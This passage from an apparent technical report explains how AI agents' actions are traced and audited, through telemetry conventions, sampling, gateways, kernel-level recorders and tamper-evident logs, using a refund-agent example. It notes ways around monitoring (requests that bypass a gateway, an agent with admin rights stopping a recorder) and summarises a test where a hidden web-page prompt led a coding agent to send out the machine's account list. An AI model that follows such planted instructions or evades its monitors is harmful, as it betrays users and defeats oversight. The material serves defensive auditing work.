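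The third prompt is 925 tokens longer than the second. At most 52 of those are the model's own request for the search, so if the program only appended to the prompt, roughly 870 came from the search result. The agent evidently received a document of some length before it requested the refund. The token counts don't show which document it received or whether that document gave the return window as 30 or 60 days.

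If content capture is on, the third `chat` span is the best place to look. Its input messages contain the customer's request, the order data and the old policy, in the order the model received them, and its output contains the model's request to refund 120 euros. The investigator can compare that amount with the arguments on the `execute_tool refund` span, because a bug could have changed it in between. Neither span contains the 150-euro rule unless the shop added it.

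A parent link in the tree shows only that one operation started another. The policy search and the refund are both children of the agent span, and no link between them shows that the search result influenced the refund. If the shop also captured the instructions and tool definitions, the third `chat` span contains most of the input needed for a replay with the new policy.

Counts and times in a trace also need care. Agent spans may include their own token totals, so adding up every span can count the same tokens twice. MCP instrumentation and the agent framework may both record the same tool call, which can make one refund look like two. Because clocks differ between machines, a payment can appear to begin before the tool call that requested it.

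### Changes since version 1.36 and the present status

Two agents in the same company can use different names for the same facts, because the conventions have changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists the changes by version:

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | New format for chat history; `gen_ai.provider.name` replaces `gen_ai.system` |
| 1.38 | An event for evaluation results; tool definitions and details of tool calls |
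| 1.39 | Conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | The `retrieval` span; counts of cached tokens |
| 1.41 | `invoke_workflow`; separate client and internal `invoke_agent` spans; counts of reasoning tokens |

Software that used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep its old names by default, so that an update does not break existing searches. An operator can replace the old names with the new ones by setting the variable `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. If the shop's support agent has switched and its payment agent has not, a search on `gen_ai.provider.name` finds only the support agent's calls, and somebody could wrongly conclude that the payment agent never called a model.

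A collector can reduce this problem by translating the names. The monitoring company Datadog (2026) reported in May 2026 that OpenTelemetry's own collector could now normalise generative-AI telemetry. The operator should record the translation rules, since the stored names may differ from those the agent produced.

As of 21 August 2026, the conventions' new repository still marked them as "Development" and had no official release. Some web pages nevertheless present them as finished. Business Tech Navigator, for example, calls them a release with "concrete attributes and trace structures" and lists a `gen_ai.tool.status` attribute that is absent from OpenTelemetry's tables for tool spans. The claim that the conventions became stable in June 2026 probably comes from confusion with their transfer to the separate repository. Wang (2026) dates the transfer to that month in *OpenTelemetry GenAI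 Conventions*, an article for the software company TrueFoundry.

OpenTelemetry's own pages fit that account. The specifications for model and agent spans are marked "Development", and the *Moved* notice links to the new repository but doesn't mention stability. That repository was online by 22 May, with 123 open issues, so the work began before June. The conventions were still unfinished in late August 2026, so names could change again. Operators who plan to keep traces for years should store the convention version with them.

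Each change also creates work for the people who maintain the instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes tests in which a team of AI agents inspects a framework, proposes a plan and writes the instrumentation. A separate tool checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code.

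### What agent products record by default

Not all products follow the recommendation to leave content out. Cloudflare, which runs websites and programs on its network, supports two agent frameworks with opposite defaults, according to Cloudflare's *Tracing*. Think stores messages and tool data only if the developer turns this on. Flue, from version 2, stores messages, instructions, tool definitions, arguments and results unless the developer turns this off.

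Think and Flue produce the same standard span structure. If the shop had built its agent with Think, the investigator would find the refund tool's span but not the amount. With Flue, the trace would also include the amount and everything the customer wrote. Operators should check the setting before the first incident.

Think and Flue create spans automatically, but a developer who calls models directly through the AI SDK library has to wrap the library first and supply the agent's identity with each call. Cloudflare records approval requests as spans inside the agent's turn, so an investigator can look there for the authority behind an action.

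Anthropic added trace export to the Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that it covers the interface for calling Claude directly, Claude Managed Agents and Anthropic's programming libraries. Developers can send the traces to the monitoring tools they already use. This is most useful for Managed Agents, where Anthropic's servers run the agent loop and the operator's instrumentation records only the calls that reach the operator's code.

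An export may also put customer data in another place. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, covers which prompt data leaves the platform and what to keep private. If the shop exports message text to a monitoring company, that company's access rules and deletion dates apply to the text as well.

### Head and tail sampling

With head sampling, a program decides whether to keep a trace when the trace begins. A common method treats part of the trace ID as a random number and keeps the trace if the number falls below a threshold, for example in the lowest tenth of the range. The program passes its decision on in the flags of the `traceparent` header, so that other programs can follow it and the stored trace isn't missing spans at random.

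Head sampling uses few resources because the programs never send most of their spans, but the decision comes too early to depend on what the agent does. When the customer's message arrives, nobody knows that it will lead to a refund. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply at the start of a span for use in sampling. For a model call, these are the operation, provider, requested model, server address and port. For a tool call, the list contains only the operation, not the arguments or results.

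With tail sampling, a collector receives all the spans and holds them for a while before deciding which traces to keep. For example, it can keep every trace that has an error or took more than 30 seconds. The refund run would meet neither condition, since it took under ten seconds and had no error. The shop would need a rule that keeps every trace with an `execute_tool refund` span.

Tail sampling saves storage but not network traffic, and it needs memory for all the traces still in progress. Every span of a trace also has to reach the same collector, or at least the same decision process. Long agent runs are hard to sample this way because a collector usually waits for a fixed period before deciding whether to keep a trace. If it waits 30 seconds and an employee approves the refund an hour later, the collector makes that decision before the payment happens.

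Sampling does the most damage to records of incidents that span several traces. On Cloudflare, as in OpenAI's trace export, each turn produces its own trace. Suppose the customer needed three messages to get her refund: one to ask about returns, one to give the order number and one to confirm. If the shop keeps each trace independently with probability p, the chance that it keeps all k traces is pᵏ. With p = 0.1 and k = 3, that is 0.001, or one incident in a thousand. The chance that it keeps none is 0.9³ = 0.729, and the chance that it keeps exactly one is 0.243, so when any traces are kept, there is usually only one.

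Raising the sampling rate doesn't help much until it is close to 100%. To have a 95% chance of keeping all three traces, the shop would need a sampling rate of about 98.3%.

The shop could instead make one sampling decision for the whole conversation, for example by applying the threshold to a number derived from the conversation ID. It would then keep all three traces together with probability 0.1. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes for the start of a span does not include the ID, so the shop's developers would have to supply it at that point themselves. They may also have to create it, because instrumentation libraries record a conversation ID only when they have one readily available.

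`gen_ai.conversation.id` is also useful after sampling. Honeycomb uses it to group all the traces of a conversation and requires it on every span. OpenTelemetry's table for tool spans does not include it, so an agent can follow the conventions and still leave its tool calls out of Honeycomb's grouping.

A tail-sampling rule for refunds would keep the third trace, in which the agent paid the refund, but might discard the first two. With content capture on, the third trace normally still contains some of the discarded content, because the agent sends the earlier conversation to the model again. If the agent found the old policy in the second turn and the history still includes it, the policy's text also appears in the third trace's prompts.

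The shop can also sample the spans and keep all the text. Some instrumentation libraries let an operator's own code upload messages to separate storage, and OpenTelemetry recommends that these libraries call the code whether or not the sampler keeps the span. Discarding a span also discards its reference to the text, so the shop should store the trace ID and conversation ID with each uploaded message.

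Operators can even let an agent choose which traces to keep. In the system that Siddharth and colleagues describe, one agent recommends rules for discarding traces to save money and asks the user before applying them. A user who approves such a rule should know which agents handle payments, because the trace of a successful refund under an outdated policy looks routine.

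## Records taken outside the agent's own code

Sampling can only keep spans that a program created, and an agent's own instrumentation doesn't record everything. Operators can fill some of the gaps by recording outside the agent's code, either at a gateway that the agent's requests pass through or in the operating system of the machine it runs on.

### What recording inside the program misses

*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that records an agent from the inside. When the agent starts, the package replaces each public method of the agent object with a wrapper. The wrapper logs the start of the call with a summary of its arguments, runs the original method, and logs the result or the error. The package also logs any marked reasoning segment in the model's answer. At runtime, it modifies common Python libraries for web requests, databases and caches so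 that calls to them produce spans.

All of this happens inside one Python process. Suppose the shop's refund tool starts a separate command-line program, `pay`, which contacts the payment system. The first request times out and `pay` retries, but both payments go through and the customer receives 240 euros. The wrapper has logged one call to the refund tool, with an amount of 120 euros and the result "paid". The agent's trace has no span for either payment request. The same gap can occur when an agent writes and runs its own script.

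AlSayyad and colleagues describe the package as low-overhead, but they didn't measure its overhead or the share of an agent's actions it records. They designed it so that a logging failure never stops the agent. That suits a shop that wants its support agent to keep answering customers, but an operator who needs an audit record might prefer a refund to fail if it can't be logged.

### Gateways

A gateway is a server between agents and the models or tools they call. The agent sends its model requests to the gateway, which forwards them to the provider and records the requests and responses.

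The data company Snowflake offers a gateway, Cortex AI Gateway, in public preview. To connect Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer sets the gateway's address and a credential in environment variables. The gateway then records each model call as a span in a Snowflake table, whether the call came from an agent framework, a notebook or a one-line script. The span includes the authenticated user, the model, the token counts and the outcome. The gateway also records calls to MCP tools that pass through it, including the identity behind each call and whether the call completed, failed or broke a policy.

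The gateway stores prompts and answers only if a separate setting is on. Its record of the third model call in the refund run would then contain the old policy and the model's request to refund 120 euros. The record of the fourth call would contain the tool's result, "paid". The gateway's copy is useful even if the agent has its own instrumentation, because a library inside the program may have shortened the text before storing it. The gateway would not record the call to `pay` itself, because `pay` contacts the payment system directly.

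Gateways differ in how they establish who made a request. Snowflake records the authenticated user. According to Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the company's AI Gateway adds a user ID to the span if the caller supplies one in a metadata header, so the ID is only as reliable as the calling program. The gateway also reads the trace ID from a Cloudflare-specific header and generates a new one if that header is missing, so an agent that sends only the standard `traceparent` header would probably end up with its model calls in separate traces. The attribute names also need checking, because Cloudflare lists the provider under `gen_ai.model.provider`, while OpenTelemetry's current conventions use `gen_ai.provider.name`.

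### Traffic that bypasses the gateway

Snowflake's statement that "no client opts out" of the gateway's records applies only to requests that reach the gateway. A developer who changes the address and uses another API key can go straight to the provider. Operators can make this harder by keeping the provider's keys on the gateway and blocking direct connections to the provider.

They can also compare the records with the provider's bill. Before it had the gateway, Snowflake compared its own telemetry with its providers' bills and found that it couldn't tie nearly 50% of its AI spending to individual engineers. The same comparison can reveal requests that bypass a gateway, but only if they use the company's account rather than an employee's personal one.

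In Claude Managed Agents, model calls start on Anthropic's servers and bypass the operator's gateway, so Anthropic's trace export is the better source. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* distinguish the spans that Anthropic's libraries emit from those that the API emits. The API's spans, which an operator receives by adding a destination in the web console, are recorded outside the agent program, much like a gateway's logs.

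### Requests that contain only new messages

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic launched message threads, a beta feature that stores the conversation on its server so that agents can send only the new messages with each later request instead of resending the whole conversation.

A gateway that stores requests as they arrive would then have only a fragment of the prompt in each record. In the refund run, the old policy would appear in the third request, as the search result, and the fourth request would contain only the result of the refund. An investigator who wants the full prompt has to find every earlier request and response in the thread and put them in order. If sampling discarded the third request, the gateway has no record of the policy text.

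Anthropic also keeps its copy of a thread only briefly. The thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use, so the copy will be gone if a customer complains the next day.

The feature reduces storage. In the earlier example of 200 model calls, the requests would contain about 79,000 prompt tokens in total instead of 8.1 million. Operators who use message threads need to keep every request, and the smaller size makes this practical.

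### Recording in the operating system

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program has to make a system call to the kernel to open a file, start another program or use the network. With eBPF, an administrator can load small programs into the Linux kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first checks that each small program will finish and will not access memory it shouldn't.

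*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both what an agent exchanges with its model and what it does on the machine. Traffic between the agent and the model is encrypted, so a recorder on the network would capture unreadable data. AgentSight instead attaches to the functions that programs call in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL to send and receive data, where it can copy the prompt before encryption and the answer after decryption. It would miss the model traffic of a program that uses an encryption library it is not attached to.

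To capture the agent's actions, AgentSight records system calls that start programs, open files and connect to the network. It builds a tree of processes rooted at the agent's process and discards events from the rest of the machine. In the double-refund case, it would record that the agent's process started `pay` and that `pay` connected to the payment system, probably twice. Two connections would strongly suggest a retry, but a retry over the same connection would produce no second connection event.

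Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an attack. They asked a coding agent to build a program whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send it to another server. AgentSight captured 521 events, from the visit to the web page to the transfer of the list, and merged them into 37. A second language model read the merged record and concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. Zheng and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate for ordinary runs, so it is hard to know how far to trust such a conclusion.

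OpenTelemetry has its own tool, OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI), which focuses on requests between programs. Version 1.0.0 is its first stable release. According to OpenTelemetry, it runs only on Linux and covers MCP and the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other model providers. Operators have to enable the extraction of model call content separately for each provider, so one who installs OBI without these settings may not get the prompts. OBI also can't derive business events, so any record of the shop's 150-euro rule has to come from the agent program.

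Both tools have wide access to the machine, and a recorder that copies decrypted traffic can also copy customers' data and passwords. An agent with administrator rights on the same machine could presumably stop the recorder, although Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof".

### Matching system events to model calls

A system event alone rarely explains why an agent acted. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The system call is the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a malicious document induced it. An investigator therefore needs to connect the event to the model call that led to it. Records that connect application events with events on the underlying machine are called cross-layer provenance.

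AgentSight combines several signals:

- The process that acted descends from the agent's process.
- The action follows a model response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- The action's arguments, such as a file name or web address, also appear in the response.

In the refund run, the refund tool starts about 20 milliseconds after the third model call ends, well within the window. The payment would fall outside the window if an employee took an hour to approve the refund, or if `pay` retried it after 30 seconds. The process tree would still connect the retry to the agent, but if the agent serves several customers at once, the tree doesn't show which customer's conversation led to it. Zheng and colleagues say that these signals "definitively establish causal relationships", which seems too strong, particularly as they don't report how many of the links were correct.

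When a program sends a request, OBI tries to link it to the incoming request that the program was handling at the time. OpenTelemetry's *Trace context association in OBI* explains that OBI follows tasks in programs written in several common languages and otherwise relies on threads and network connections. It can lose the link when a program puts work in a queue, retries it later or handles several requests on one thread. The outgoing request may then start a new trace or attach to the wrong parent.

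Passing the trace context on to the next program is also difficult. OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* states that OBI does not do this at the network level by default. If the operator turns it on, OBI can't write the `traceparent` header into encrypted requests from most programs, so it puts the context in the network packets instead. Only other programs that OBI observes can use that context, and proxies discard it. A gateway between the agent and the model is a kind of proxy, so it would probably break the trace.

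### ExecWeave and false matches

The system in *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) keeps what the agent program reported separate from what the system itself observed on the machine. It then joins the two records in a graph that includes the evidence for each link, and treats each match as a claim that can be wrong.

Suppose the agent reports that a tool ran a command s. ExecWeave collects the set K(s) of observed processes that fit the command and started in a window of up to 3 seconds. The window closes earlier if the tool call finishes or the agent reports another command. The rule for the matching process φ(s) is

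φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}, and φ(s) = ⊥ otherwise,

where ⊥ means that ExecWeave makes no link. If two processes fit, it does not guess. It also labels each link from this rule as inferred and not as proof of cause.

The rule fails when ExecWeave misses the right process and observes a wrong one that fits. Let d be the chance that it observes the right process, and suppose it always observes a second process with the same program name. With probability d, K(s) contains both and ExecWeave makes no link. With probability 1 − d, K(s) contains only the wrong process and ExecWeave links the command to it, so every link it makes in this situation is false.

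This matters because ExecWeave's portable collector, which also supports Windows and macOS, does not use eBPF. It checks at intervals which processes are running, and a short process can start and finish between two checks. Wong and Chen measured how often this happened on Linux, with 30 runs for each combination of process length and interval. These are some of the results:

| Median process duration | Time between checks | Processes observed, out of 30 |
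|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 |

If `pay` ran for 61 milliseconds and the collector checked every 100, d would be about 0.7. With a second `pay` process in the window, ExecWeave would make a false link about 30% of the time and no link otherwise. An eBPF probe runs when the event happens, so it doesn't have this gap.

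Wong and Chen also tested the matching rule on artificial event lists. A rule that always chose the nearest process made false links where ExecWeave made none, but a simpler rule that compared only the program's path did as well as ExecWeave's. ExecWeave could also make the false link described above. Wong and Chen don't claim an accuracy figure for real runs.

ExecWeave's one real run used AutoGen, a framework for several cooperating agents, with a model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded four model requests and four responses, and linked three agents to the same process. The operating system's evidence alone therefore could not show which agent had opened a connection.

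### The cost of recording

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three programming tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. With AgentSight, exploring a code repository took 3.4% longer (132.33 seconds instead of 127.98), writing code 4.9% longer and compiling the repository 0.4% longer. The average slowdown was 2.9%, which fits their claim of less than 3%, but two of the tasks slowed by more than that. They don't report how much the times varied between runs. Because model response times vary, the difference of about one second on the writing task could be chance.

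ExecWeave's portable collector added much more overhead in its own tests. The median increase in running time was 408.8% on a task that otherwise took 0.09 seconds, 85.2% on one of 1.3 seconds and 62.3% on one of 4.1 seconds. These tasks performed file operations and started processes, but made no model calls. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model would probably slow down by a smaller percentage. The two sets of figures therefore don't show how much more overhead ExecWeave would add on the same work.

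### Comparing the recording points

To investigate the double refund, the shop would want the gateway's copy of the prompt, the operating system's record of `pay`, and the agent program's record of the customer and the 150-euro rule. The shop would still have to check the payment system's ledger, because local recording covers only what happens on the machine itself. The table assumes that the operator has turned on content capture and protects the records against later changes.

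| Recording point | Prompt | Tool arguments | Actual side effect | Responsible identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent code | Yes, if the instrumentation covers the model call | Yes, for instrumented tools | Only the result the tool returned | Customer, approver and rule, if developers add them |
| Gateway | Yes, but possibly spread over many requests | As the model requested them; as executed only for tools behind the gateway | Only the reported result | Authenticated user, or an ID the caller supplied |
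| Operating system | Yes, if probes cover the encryption library | Often, from commands, file names and decrypted traffic | Local processes, file access and connections, but not effects on other machines | Process; the agent or customer only through matching |

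## Logs that can serve as audit evidence

If the customer's bank or a court questions the shop's account of the refund, better instrumentation won't resolve the dispute, because the shop wrote the records, stores them and could have changed them. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge the records without simply trusting the shop, therefore needs more than a trace.

| Property | What the auditor wants to establish | Weakness of an ordinary trace |
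|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Every refund the agent made has a record | Sampling or a crash can remove a run without leaving a gap |
| Order | The policy search came before the payment request | Clocks on different machines disagree |
| Identity | Which agent acted, and for which customer | Any program can copy a trace ID |
| Authority | The 150-euro rule applied that day, or a named employee approved | The standard attributes don't cover it |
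| Integrity | Nobody changed the amount afterwards | An administrator can edit the storage |
| Retention | The record still exists when the dispute begins | Many systems delete traces within weeks |

### How a hash chain exposes an edit

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short value called a digest. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same digest, and even a small change to the input gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest.

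A hash chain uses these digests to tie each log record to all the earlier ones. Let rᵢ be record number i, and let ‖ mean joining two pieces of data end to end. Then

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) ‖ rᵢ)

where h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. These are three records from the refund run, with invented and shortened digests:

| i | Record rᵢ | Stored h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy search returned returns-v1, 60 days | `7b20...` |
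| 2 | Agent requested refund, order A-1047, 120 euros | `1f86...` |
| 3 | Payment system replied "paid" | `a95e...` |

Suppose an employee later changes 120 to 20 in record 2. The auditor joins `7b20...` to the edited record, computes the digest and gets `e4c9...`, which doesn't match the stored `1f86...`. If the employee also replaces the stored digest with `e4c9...`, the auditor's calculation for record 3 starts from `e4c9...` and no longer gives the stored `a95e...`. To hide the edit, the employee has to recompute every digest from record 2 to the end of the log.

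The auditor has to hash exactly the same bytes as the program that wrote the log. This is difficult with JSON because two programs can write the same record with its fields in a different order. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, therefore requires a canonical form, which is one fixed way to write each JSON object. Every record includes the digest of the whole previous record, so the chain works much like the one above. Because a record's digest appears only in the next record, someone could edit the last record without breaking the chain.

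### What a hash chain misses

A valid chain does not show that every event was logged. The second payment in the double refund would be missing from the shop's log, and every digest would still be correct. A chain also preserves any false records that enter it, such as a mistaken "paid".

Someone can also delete the end of a log. Without record 3, records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. Sharif tries to make such deletions detectable by ending each session with a closing record, which contains a digest of the session and, ideally, a count of its records. A closing record can also be missing because the session crashed, and Sharif recommends that monitoring software then add one marked as crash recovery. An employee who deletes the last few records could therefore make the deletion look like a crash.

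Deleting a whole session is easier still, because each session in Sharif's format starts a new chain. If someone deleted the refund session, every other session's chain would remain valid, so the shop would need a separate chained list of sessions to notice the loss.

The most serious weakness is that SHA-256 uses no secret. Anyone who controls the whole log can change the amount and quickly recompute all the later digests. The new chain is as valid as the old one, so only someone who kept the old final digest can detect the change. The chain is still useful because one short digest is much easier to keep safe than an entire log.

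### Signatures, anchors and Merkle trees

The program that writes a record can add a digital signature, which it computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. An administrator who can edit the log but doesn't have the private key can't produce valid signatures for the edited records. But if the shop holds the key, it can sign a rewritten log.

In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) warn that a valid signature shows who produced a record but not that its contents are true. The signer can also claim later that someone stole the key. Changes made before signing are undetectable, so a program that signs only at the end of a long conversation leaves earlier messages unprotected until then.

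The value of the records as evidence therefore depends on who signs them. Sharif allows an agent with a weak or unverified identity to write its own records. For agents whose identity an outside authority has confirmed, Sharif recommends an independent recorder with its own key, such as a gateway. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a similar proposal, the platform that operates the log signs the records, so an agent can't forge its own history, but the auditor still has to trust the platform.

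External anchoring makes the full rewrite detectable. The shop sends its latest digest to an outside party, such as a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement that the digest existed at a certain time. If the shop anchors h(3) and somebody later edits or deletes any of the three records, the digest recomputed from the log no longer matches the anchored one. A record isn't protected until the next anchoring, so if the shop anchors once a day at midnight, an employee has almost 15 hours to alter a refund logged at 9:12 in the morning.

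A dishonest shop could also prepare two versions of its log, anchor both and show the auditor whichever suits it. A timestamp authority signs any digest it receives and cannot detect that another version exists. To prevent this, the shop has to publish its digests where everyone sees the same sequence.

Logs of this kind usually rely on a Merkle tree, which combines digests in pairs. Let a, b, c and d be the digests of four records, and write H for SHA-256. The top of the tree, called the root, is

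root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

To show that record 2 is in the log, the shop gives the auditor the record, the digest a and the combined digest H(c ‖ d). The auditor computes b from the record, combines it with the two supplied digests to get the root, and compares this root with the published one. The auditor doesn't see the other three records, which helps if they concern other customers. For a log of about a million records, a proof like this needs only 20 digests. With a simple chain, the auditor would need every record from record 2 up to the next anchored digest.

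A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's records unchanged and adds new ones only at the end. *Agent Record* (2026), another proposal, assigns this check to witnesses who are independent of the log's operator. They countersign each root and publish their signatures elsewhere. The operator could then show two versions of its log only if the witnesses cooperated with it or failed to compare roots.

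None of these methods can recover an event that nobody submitted. For that, the auditor needs a second record from someone with no reason to omit the same event. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each outside service record requests as they arrive, so that the auditor doesn't have to rely on the agent's report. If the payment system's ledger lists two payments for order A-1047 and the agent's log lists one, the auditor has found the retry. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this fails if the service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

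Writing a record before the action also helps, because a crash just after a payment can destroy an ordinary span. The August 2026 revision of Sharif's format requires high-risk systems to write one record before any action that moves money and a second with the result. After a crash, the shop would still have the first record and would know to check its ledger.

Two details of this scheme could mislead an auditor. The first record may have the outcome "success", which in that record means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so a careless search for successful refunds could count the same refund twice. The program also uses a field in each record to mark it as written before or after the action, and a dishonest program could set this field falsely. Sharif treats a record marked as written before the action as proof that the decision came first, but that seems too strong unless an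 outside timestamp supports it.

### Three Internet-Drafts

The proposals by Sharif, by Kühlewind and Birkholz, and by Birkholz and colleagues are Internet-Drafts, working documents on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. All three are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards. Sharif's term "standard logging format" and the label "Standards Track" on two of the three drafts describe only the status their authors hope for.

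| | Agent audit trail | Delegation architecture | Conversation records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 19 August 2026 | 7 September 2026 | 31 August 2026 |
| Basic unit | One record per event, chained within a session | Four types of record, linked across organisations | One file per conversation |
| Text of prompts and results | Excluded; digests only | Either, with digests preferred for tool results | Included, with reasoning text where available |
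| Who records | The agent or an independent recorder | Each party, with an independent auditing service | A recording tool named in the file |
| Protection | Hash chain, with optional signatures and timestamps | Optional evidence about the recording system, and a public log | Signature over the file, with optional registration in a public log |

Kühlewind and Birkholz answer the question of authority most thoroughly. They use the example of a traveller who asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Her agent contacted a booking agency's agent, which contacted an airline's agent, and without linked records she can't find out which agent made the mistake.

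In the refund run, an interaction record would contain the customer's request, and an action record from the payment system would contain the payment. If the support agent passed the payment to another agent, a delegation record would show what that agent was allowed to do. Authorisation transition records would list each change in the agent's permissions and its date, such as when the shop raised the refund limit to 150 euros. By applying these changes in order, the auditor can work out which limit was in force at the time of the refund. OpenTelemetry's trace context has no fields for any of this, so Kühlewind and Birkholz propose extending it or adding separate headers.

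Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is only an outline. The field names in its examples are placeholders, and it leaves the exact record formats to future work. They name the conversation format as the main candidate for recording what the user and the agent said to each other, so an operator may eventually be able to use that format together with the proposal.

A file in the conversation format can include the customer's message, the complete policy text and the arguments of the refund request. It comes closest to the event log an investigator would want to read. But a summary with the session's start and end times is in an unsigned header, so an auditor should take the times from the signed part of the file.

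Sahu (2026), in *Agent Action Receipts*, names several more drafts on signed or chained agent records and states that neither signing nor chaining is new. Because so many proposals overlap, an operator who chooses one now may have to convert the records later. Even a single proposal can change within months. Sharif's first version, from March, didn't include the field for whether a record came before or after the action, but the August version requires it, so logs in the March format don't satisfy the August rules.

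### Storing digests or storing content

Sharif prohibits storing raw inputs and outputs in the audit log to protect privacy. The log would include digests of the refund tool's arguments and the policy search's result, but not the refund amount or the policy text.

This can settle a narrow dispute. If the shop still has both policies, it can compute the digest of each and see which one matches the log. A match with the 60-day policy would show that the agent received it. But the digest covers the whole search result, so if that included a relevance score or the time of the search, the shop would also have to reproduce those exactly for either policy to match.

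If the text is gone, the digest is of little use to an investigator, who cannot use it to read an instruction, notice that a document was out of date, or rerun the decision with the new policy. The same applies to the optional digest of the agent's reasoning text, which can confirm that a text presented later is the original only if somebody kept that text.

Digests also protect privacy less well than they seem to, because someone can often recover a short message by guessing. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a digest of the full content to recover the original data, which is true of a long and unpredictable message. But suppose the refund tool's only arguments are a four-digit order number and an amount in cents up to 150 euros. With 10,000 order numbers and 15,000 amounts, there are 150 million combinations, and an ordinary computer can try them all within minutes. To prevent this,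 the shop can add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and store that value with the text. Once the shop deletes both, guessing is no longer practical.

It is sensible to keep digests in the protected log and the text in a separate store with its own access rules and deletion dates. Sharif requires this separation for operators who keep raw data for debugging. The shop can then give an auditor the log without showing every customer's messages, and release the text of one conversation when a dispute requires it. The auditor checks that text against its digest. The shop has to back up the text store as carefully as the log, because the log alone is of little use to an investigator.

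Kühlewind and Birkholz note that registering a digest in a public log reveals that an interaction took place and when, even if the log contains no text. The identifiers that link records across companies can also show an outside company how large the shop's workflow is and who took part in it. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing these identifiers with opaque ones at the boundary between companies.

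### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems. Most of these are either used in areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and access to essential services, or part of products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. An agent that screens job applicants is probably high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably isn't.

In the Act, a "provider" is a company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider need not be the company that serves the language model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses the system in its work. An operator that builds an agent for its own use can be both.

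| Article | Whom it concerns | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, through the design of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers | Keep the logs for an appropriate period, at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* page ties the level of detail in the logs to the system's intended purpose. The next paragraphs of the article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, require the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. Article 12 doesn't list prompts, tool calls or approvals and doesn't require a hash chain, so a provider has to decide which of these the system's purpose calls for.

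Only certain biometric systems have a more specific list of what to log, which includes the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, which is unfinished company guidance, presents a similar list as the minimum for every high-risk system, but Birkholz and colleagues correctly limit it to biometric identification. BAUER GROUP separates the duties of providers and deployers. The appliedAI Institute gives the same six-month minimum for Article 26(6).

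The words "under their control" in Article 19 matter for agents because the records are often spread over several companies. A company that sells a recruitment agent may never receive the logs from a customer's servers, in which case the customer has to keep them. If the agent runs on a platform that deletes records after 30 days, the customer should export them before then.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the areas in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Cuatrecasas, also a law firm, adds that the Omnibus clarifies a grace period in Article 111(2), so companies with systems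 already on the market may want to check whether it covers them.

Sharif's August revision still gives the old date and attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 instead of Article 19. Companies that follow the format should therefore check its legal claims against the Act.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, could eventually give providers more detail on what to log. It was still a Draft International Standard when Birkholz and colleagues cited it in February 2026. At that stage, national standards bodies vote and comment on the text, which can still change. Sharif describes it as a standard on the lifecycle of AI systems, which doesn't match its title. A company should check the standard's current status in ISO's catalogue before promising in a contract to follow it.

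### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

Six months is short for some disputes. Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems, partly because audits and investigations take time, and Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records of all agent conversations for at least 12 months. They also note that the payment card industry's security standard requires 12 months of logs, with the latest three months immediately available. If the shop's agent handles card payments, that rule may matter more to the shop than the AI Act.

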